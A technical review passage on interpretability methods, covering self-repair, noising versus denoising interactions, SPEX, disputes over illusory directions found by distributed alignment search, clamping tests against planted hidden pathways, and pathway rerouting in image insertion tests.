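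Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. At a factor of 0, which ablates the layer, the next layer often added back some of the missing content. They caution that the extreme settings create unnatural states and that this last response may have a separate cause. Still, small changes produced small responses of the same kind, which is hard to explain if the correction is only a reaction to extreme damage.

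The pattern was missing in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw backup heads, so it can't be the whole explanation. Self-repair seems to include several different effects. LayerNorm's contribution is a by-product of changing the vector's length, so it isn't evidence of a second mechanism. Erasure is part of the network's normal computation. Backup heads can compensate for a removed head, but on these prompts the network may use most of that capacity only after an ablation.

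Researchers can reduce the by-products by avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length the most, or by holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. They can also restrict what later components do, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that forcing later neurons back into their usual ranges can itself trigger compensation later in the network.

### How much a part's effect depends on the other parts

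Noising and denoising a component, which Heimersheim and Nanda warned aren't mirror images, can give very different estimates of its importance. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the gap is an interaction effect, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

interaction = (effect of noising) − (effect of denoising).

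The noising effect is the clean output minus the output after one activation is corrupted. The denoising effect is the output after one activation is restored, minus the fully corrupted output. With (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, the small networks give these values for x2:

| Network | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(x1, x2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
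| min(x1, x2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The two-input example | −2 | 1 | −3 |

A negative interaction means that the rest of the network, when clean, reduces what the component adds. The −3 comes entirely from the hidden pathway, 3·max(0, x1 − x2).

For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature).

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted activations, and δ_B is the same difference for everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. The curvature describes how far those later layers depart from linear between the two runs. If they are linear there, apart from a constant, the interaction is zero at any distance. The formula gives only an upper limit, but when the researchers gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction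 did grow roughly in proportion to the distance.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

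Neither denoising nor noising ranks parts reliably on its own. Denoising ranked one of the main name movers first, with an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference. Noising ranked it twelfth, with an effect of 0.294, as would be expected of a part with substitutes. Noising placed all nine heads that help detect the repeated name in the top 26, the size of the circuit, but denoising placed only one of them there. Restoring one of these heads does little in a sentence where no name repeats, because the head then has nothing to pass on that other heads can use.

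In the same experiments, ablating the name movers hardly changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them. If these heads were substitutes for the name movers, they should have mattered more. Other backup heads did respond. One head in layer 11 reduced the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but increased it by 0.24 after the name movers were ablated. So a negative interaction shows that something else in the network reduces a head's effect, but it doesn't identify what.

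Interactions between large groups can be just as misleading. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit's activations are replaced.

(Some benchmarks for circuit methods use small transformers that a program compiles from code. Interactions were essentially zero in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on them without being able to handle the redundancy in trained models.)

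### Testing combinations

One remedy is to remove several parts together. This works well when researchers already suspect which parts are interchangeable, as Wang and colleagues did when they ablated all the name movers at once. Without such a guess, there are too many sets to try. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Testing a few sampled sets can miss large effects. When Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, removing random sets and whole classes of heads revealed only small gaps between the circuit's performance and the full model's. They found the large gaps by adding heads to a set one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap.

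The Shapley value averages a part's effect over different sets of removed parts, which gives redundant parts some credit but divides it among them. If ten parts are interchangeable, each receives a tenth of the credit, and a researcher who keeps only high-scoring parts may discard all ten. The average also includes runs in which most of the network is missing, where the model may have stopped working for other reasons before the last interchangeable part is removed.

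*SPEX* (Justin Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the combinations themselves. Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although the two words are positive only as a pair.

SPEX writes the output as a sum over sets of features,

f(m) = Σ F(k) · (−1)^(number of features in both k and m),

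where m is the set of features left in place and F(k) is the strength of the interaction among the features in k. For max and min at (1, 1), the coefficients are:

| Set k | max | min |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 alone | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| x2 alone | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| x1 and x2 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The coefficients for single inputs are identical in the two networks, so scores for separate features can't distinguish the networks. The coefficient for the pair has opposite signs in the two networks.

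SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every set by assuming that there are few of them and that each involves only a few features. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into groups whose totals can be measured. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one. SPEX then applies planned shifts to the masks. Each shift keeps or flips a coefficient's sign depending on which features the coefficient involves, so the pattern of signs identifies those features. The decoding step comes from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy lines.

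SPEX predicted a language model's outputs under random masking up to 20% better than methods that score features separately, on inputs with up to about 1,000 features that were too long for earlier interaction methods. When a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball and negative ones between parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy, since one part of a dog is often enough to recognise the dog.

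Finding interactions among features takes many model runs. Butler and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for an input with 100 features, which is far fewer than the 79 million possible sets of up to five features but still too many for a large model. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs because it assumes that important large interactions usually contain important smaller ones.

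SPEX can also fail when the interactions aren't sparse, as happens with heavy redundancy. For example, the maximum of ten inputs that all equal 1 falls only if all ten are missing, which happens in one of the 1,024 possible sets. Apart from the constant, every coefficient has the same size, 1/1,024, so there is no small group of large coefficients to find. Shapley sampling does better here because each random order eventually removes the last copy, and the output drops at that step.

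### What a null result and a large effect allow us to conclude

If ablating a head doesn't change the output, the network can produce that output on the tested inputs without the head's usual activation, as long as everything else is in place. That is enough for an engineer who wants to delete only that head. It doesn't justify deleting two heads that were each tested alone, as the max network shows. It also doesn't show that the head contributed nothing, since other parts may have cancelled its contribution or made up for its removal.

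A large effect shows that the output is sensitive to changing the part's activation to the replacement value. If the replacement is fair, the intact network was relying on the part in that context. But the part may be useless without others, and its effect isn't a share of the total, since each input in the min network could be credited with 100% of the output.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining activation patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations. Using both noising (corrupting part of a clean run) and denoising (restoring part of a corrupted run) would detect parts whose outputs are combined by a maximum or minimum, but not every kind of redundancy. In a network that outputs the majority vote of three parts, corrupting one part of a clean run changes nothing, because the other two still agree.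 Restoring one part of a corrupted run also changes nothing, because one vote isn't a majority. Both tests therefore miss all three parts, even though each has a Shapley value of one third.

To show that a part never matters to an output, a researcher would have to find that removing it has no effect, no matter which other parts are also removed. Nobody can check every combination in a large network, so researchers who claim that a part is unimportant should state which other parts they removed with it.

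## Can a removal test succeed through the wrong mechanism?

Researchers usually count an intervention as a success if the output changes as they predicted. The two-input example shows how the output can change as predicted for the wrong reason. Suppose a network computes h1 + h2 + 3·max(0, h1 − h2), and its answer is "high" when the result is above 1.5 and "low" otherwise, so (0, 0) gives "low" and (1, 1) gives "high". A researcher who believes that h1 carries the answer tests this by copying h1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), and predicts that the answer will change to "high".

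| Activations copied into the run on (0, 0) | Output | Output without the term 3·max(0, h1 − h2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (low) | 0 (low) |
| h1 | 4 (high) | 1 (low) |
| h2 | 1 (low) | 1 (low) |
| h1 and h2 | 2 (high) | 2 (high) |

The prediction holds for h1 but fails for h2, so the researcher concludes that only h1 carries the answer. But h1 and h2 contribute equally on all the data. Patching h1 changes the answer only because it makes the two activations unequal, which switches on the hidden pathway.

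Grant and colleagues call this pernicious divergence. Two years before their paper, researchers had begun arguing about whether it affects real language models. The argument was over experiments that patch a single direction in a layer instead of a whole component.

### A direction made of two halves

A direction v in activation space is a weighted mixture of a layer's activations. To patch along it, a researcher measures how far each run's activation extends along v and moves the receiving activation until the two match:

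h_patched = h + (p′ − p)·v,

where v has length one, and p and p′ are the extents of the receiving and supplying activations. Distributed alignment search learns v by adjusting it until the output changes as predicted.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that such a patch can succeed only if the two runs differ along v and moving along v can change the output. A search can get these properties from two unrelated directions. Activity along one, called disconnected, varies between inputs but doesn't affect the later layers. Activity along the other, called dormant, is the same on all inputs but would affect the later layers if it changed. If v mixes the two, the disconnected direction supplies a difference between the runs, and the patch writes that difference into the dormant direction.

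The smallest example has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x) on an input x. The output is 2·h2 + h3, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. The table shows the result when the receiving input is 1 and the supplying input is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
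| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture works as well as h3, although patching h1 or h2 alone has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the two-name task. The model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in its neuron activations that seemed to carry the information.

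For comparison, the researchers patched the whole MLP, and also patched along the learned direction after removing the part of it that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so they map at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. The researchers also learned a direction in the residual stream and removed the part of it that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

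| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

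A 100% reduction removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger reduction reverses it. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when a part that can't affect anything by itself was removed, as the theory predicts for a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two communicating components. The information passes through the MLP's neurons whether or not the model uses it there, and the output weights can write almost anything into the residual stream. In one test, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a mechanism learned in training, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

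The same argument applies to the weight edits that Meng and colleagues used to insert facts into GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate such an edit in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on one direction, but the intervention stopped working when they removed the ignored part of that direction. This adds to the doubt about whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored.

### Illusion or discovery?

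Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common but deny that they are illusions. In their view, the directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and a good method ought to find them.

They also argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output is a bad test, because h3 fails it in the three-unit network. Changes that leave 2·h2 + h3 the same don't affect the output, and the h3 direction is partly made up of such a change. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5.

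That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the failure worse, but the output then reaches 5. The misleading mixture of h1 and h2 gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. So neither version of the test favours the sound direction, which supports their doubts about the test in this network. This happens because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. An MLP with 768 outputs gives the test more information.

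They also object that the effect is small. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right, and directions they had found in earlier work succeeded about 85% of the time. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, because several components share this job, and three components that each shifted the difference by half would together reliably reverse the answer.

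Even a partial effect of 46.7% needs explaining when patching the whole MLP gives −8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the three-unit network, the equal mixture of h1 and h2 raises the output by 4, the opposite mixture (h1 minus h2) lowers it by 4, and h3 raises it by 4, for a total of 4. In GPT-2's MLP, the directions the search left out would have to contribute about −55%.

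Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their result could be described as two real signals that normally cancel. They doubt that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair, and the experiment with random weights supports their view.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the excess to the training objective. The usual loss keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the new answer, so the search favours directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally offset. On film reviews, a direction learned in the last state of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they changed the loss to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

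Only a normalisation step and the output weights follow that last state, so the excess there can't come from a hidden pathway in a later layer. An unusually large effect is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't identify the cause. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

### Planting a pathway to find out

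In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work for the right reason, so researchers can't check whether a detector of false successes is accurate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, published in September 2026, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

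Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·z − b),

where z is the input to an MLP after the patched layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than u·z ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. A patch that pushes z past the threshold switches the unit on, just as unequal activations switch on max(0, h1 − h2).

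Liu and Chen connected the planted units to the rest of the model in four ways:

| Pathway | What it acts on | What is unusual when it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The output, through new units | Units that are always zero become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of the neurons can leave their natural ranges |
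| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

They then reran every successful intervention with the planted units switched off. If the answer flipped, the success had come through the wrong mechanism.

They graded each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

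Two of the detectors measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones. The first uses the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the second uses the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local principal component analysis, or local PCA). On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and with every kind of pathway. The patches that worked for the wrong reason were usually closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen suggest that with a planted pathway, a small change can tip the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

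On the "is" or "are" task, the same distances scored anywhere from 0.20 to 0.62, so a researcher wouldn't know which way to read them. A detector that always scored 0.21 would be useful, because the researcher could reverse its output.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the patch. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range. If the patch worked through ordinary computation, the answer should survive. Their score is

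(margin after the patch − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin,

where the margin is how far the output favours the patched run's answer, and a negative score counts as zero.

In the two-input example, the margin is the output minus the threshold of 1.5. Patching h1 gives an output of 4 and a margin of 2.5. The term max(0, h1 − h2) is zero on all the data, so clamping sets it to zero, which lowers the output to 1 and the margin to −0.5. The natural margins have sizes 1.5 and 0.5, with a median of 1. The score is 3 because removing the abnormal activity lowers the patched margin by three times that median.

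The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and both tasks. The method in the last row also moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping.

| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
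| Clamping with the extra step | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works when individual neurons leave their natural ranges. The high scores for silent pathways are unsurprising, because clamping switches off the planted units almost directly, and Liu and Chen also switched off those units to decide which successes were false. They treat those scores as a check that the method runs correctly. No detector was reliable on the in-range pathways, which are the harder and more informative case. For Qwen on the pronoun task, the score was 0.48 even with the extra step, about the same as guessing.

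On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes went through the planted hidden pathways, except when those pathways were in-range. On the other task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and pathway. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for pushing later activations away from natural ones, which cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5% but lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

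Barring the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal made the penalty much less effective. On the pronoun task, the restricted search still found successes, and at least 92% of them went through the planted pathways.

### How often does it happen in unmodified models?

Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models as their developers released them. They counted a success as suspect if clamping reduced it by more than one typical margin. With ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model or task, and none were in Qwen.

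In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search with only a few directions excluded succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. But in Qwen2.5-7B, on the choice between "is" and "are", 49 of 154 successes were suspect (about 32%). Excluding a few more directions gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). All of these suspect cases came from patching the prompt's last token at layer 20. They involved neurons that are normally active, not dormant, but had left their usual ranges.

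Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no one can switch off a natural pathway to confirm them. A low count is only weak evidence that false successes are rare. When they applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of false successes in which individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention.

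The results favour Wu and colleagues on how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways, at least for standard interventions and pathways that clamping can detect. But they favour Makelov and colleagues on method, because a search optimised only for its effect on the output will find a direction that works through a hidden pathway if that is the easiest route. A high success rate for a learned direction therefore doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

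Some practical tools still judge patches without looking at the later layers. The library *reward-lens* flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations exceeds 2, then uses the size of the patch's effect to decide whether the divergence is harmful. Effect size does little to show whether a successful patch is genuine, because successful patches usually have large effects. That leaves only the distance to judge by, and Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 in the benchmark.

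The library also scores the reliability of the whole experiment as the share of components it has not labelled pernicious, and warns the user when the score falls below 0.7. In the two-input example, the distance check misses the patch on h1, as it missed the zeroing of h2, so the library would give the experiment a perfect score even though the success is false. Rerunning each patch with the later neurons clamped would catch this false success, but would require an extra run per patch.

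### Masks that draw their own picture

The same problem arises when researchers remove parts of an image. An insertion test records only the output, so a partly restored image can get a high score even if the network recognises it through different internal channels from those it used for the original.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To see how far it could go, they optimised explanations directly for the insertion test. Their method learns five nested masks, which replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, but not the network, to maximise the network's score for its original answer. The average of the five masks then ranks the pixels.

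On ImageNet photographs, this method got an insertion score of 0.729 with the network VGG16, while the best established method got 0.487. With ResNet-50, the scores were 0.849 and 0.566. But the maps were scattered fragments, and their deletion scores were worse than those of every established method.

To find out whether the scores depended on the network's original reasoning, Zhang and McMillan used ablation. They ran the network on the intact photograph and set channels in its last convolutional block to zero one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss did the most damage to the original answer. They stopped when the answer's probability had fallen to half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still at zero and calculated

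ρ = insertion score without the channels / normal insertion score.

A low ρ means that the network depended on the same channels for the restored pictures as for the original photograph, and a ρ near 1 means that it didn't need those channels for the restored pictures.

| Explanation method | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Optimised masks | 0.793 | 0.822 |
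| Optimised masks with the gradient filter | 0.360 | 0.422 |

The optimised masks kept about 80% of their score. When the researchers instead removed the same number of channels at random from VGG16, every method kept more than 99%, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the other methods' drop in score.

Their second test starts from a completely black picture. They used the method to optimise masks that would make the network recognise each of the 999 categories it had not already assigned to that picture. The masks succeeded for 93% to 100% of the categories, depending on the network. The black picture contains no evidence for any of these categories, but the masks can succeed by blending the black with the replacement colour into a pattern that acts as a new picture.

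ClipGrad, the gradient filter in the last row of the table, restricts how optimisation can improve the masks. The gradient shows how each internal activation would have to change to raise the score. If that change would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. With this filter, success on black pictures fell to about 0.1%. The insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still slightly above those of the established methods. A looser version of the filter reached 0.566 and 0.626 with a somewhat higher ρ.

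The two tests don't always agree. A third version of the filter had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, close to the established methods, but still succeeded on 95% of the black pictures. A researcher who measured only ρ would have missed this. In the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where the researchers removed image patches instead of channels, ρ hardly separated the methods. The optimised masks scored 0.453, while two established methods scored 0.462 and 0.467.

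### Does the ablation check have the same weakness?

Zhang and McMillan use ablation to check a form of occlusion, so any fault in the ablation could affect their conclusion. They acknowledge that setting channels to zero can create unnatural states inside the network. They also tried replacing channels with their means, but this sometimes raised the insertion score, giving a ρ above 1 that was hard to interpret. They have not tried replacing them with activations from other images.

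How much this matters depends on what comes after the ablated channels. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the picture and passes the averages straight to a final weighted sum. Zeroing a channel only removes its term from each category's total, so the ablation can't activate a hidden pathway in a later layer. VGG16 has further layers with max(0, x) after the ablated block, so ablation could activate a hidden pathway there. The two networks gave similar results, so such a pathway is unlikely to have produced the high ρ.

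Redundancy is harder to rule out. The search for channels stops when the original answer has lost half its probability, so other channels that support that answer may remain. The optimised masks could then be activating those remaining channels more strongly than usual, instead of working through channels that don't normally support the answer. Removing more channels makes this less likely. When the researchers continued until only a quarter of the probability was left in VGG16, the optimised masks still kept 73% of their score, while the other methods kept between 21% and 28%.

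The black-picture test and a direct comparison of activations don't depend on ablation, so they would still be evidence of rerouting if the ablation were flawed. In the comparison, the optimised masks moved the activations in VGG16's last block much further from their original state than the other methods did. Without these two results, a high ρ would show only that the insertion score can persist after particular channels are removed.

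The clamping test has a related weakness. Forcing each neuron into its natural range can still produce a combination of values that no prompt produces, so a genuine patch might lose its effect and look false. Both checks are more useful for comparing methods under the same intervention than for certifying a single method. Zhang and McMillan make the same point about ρ, which has no threshold separating faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.
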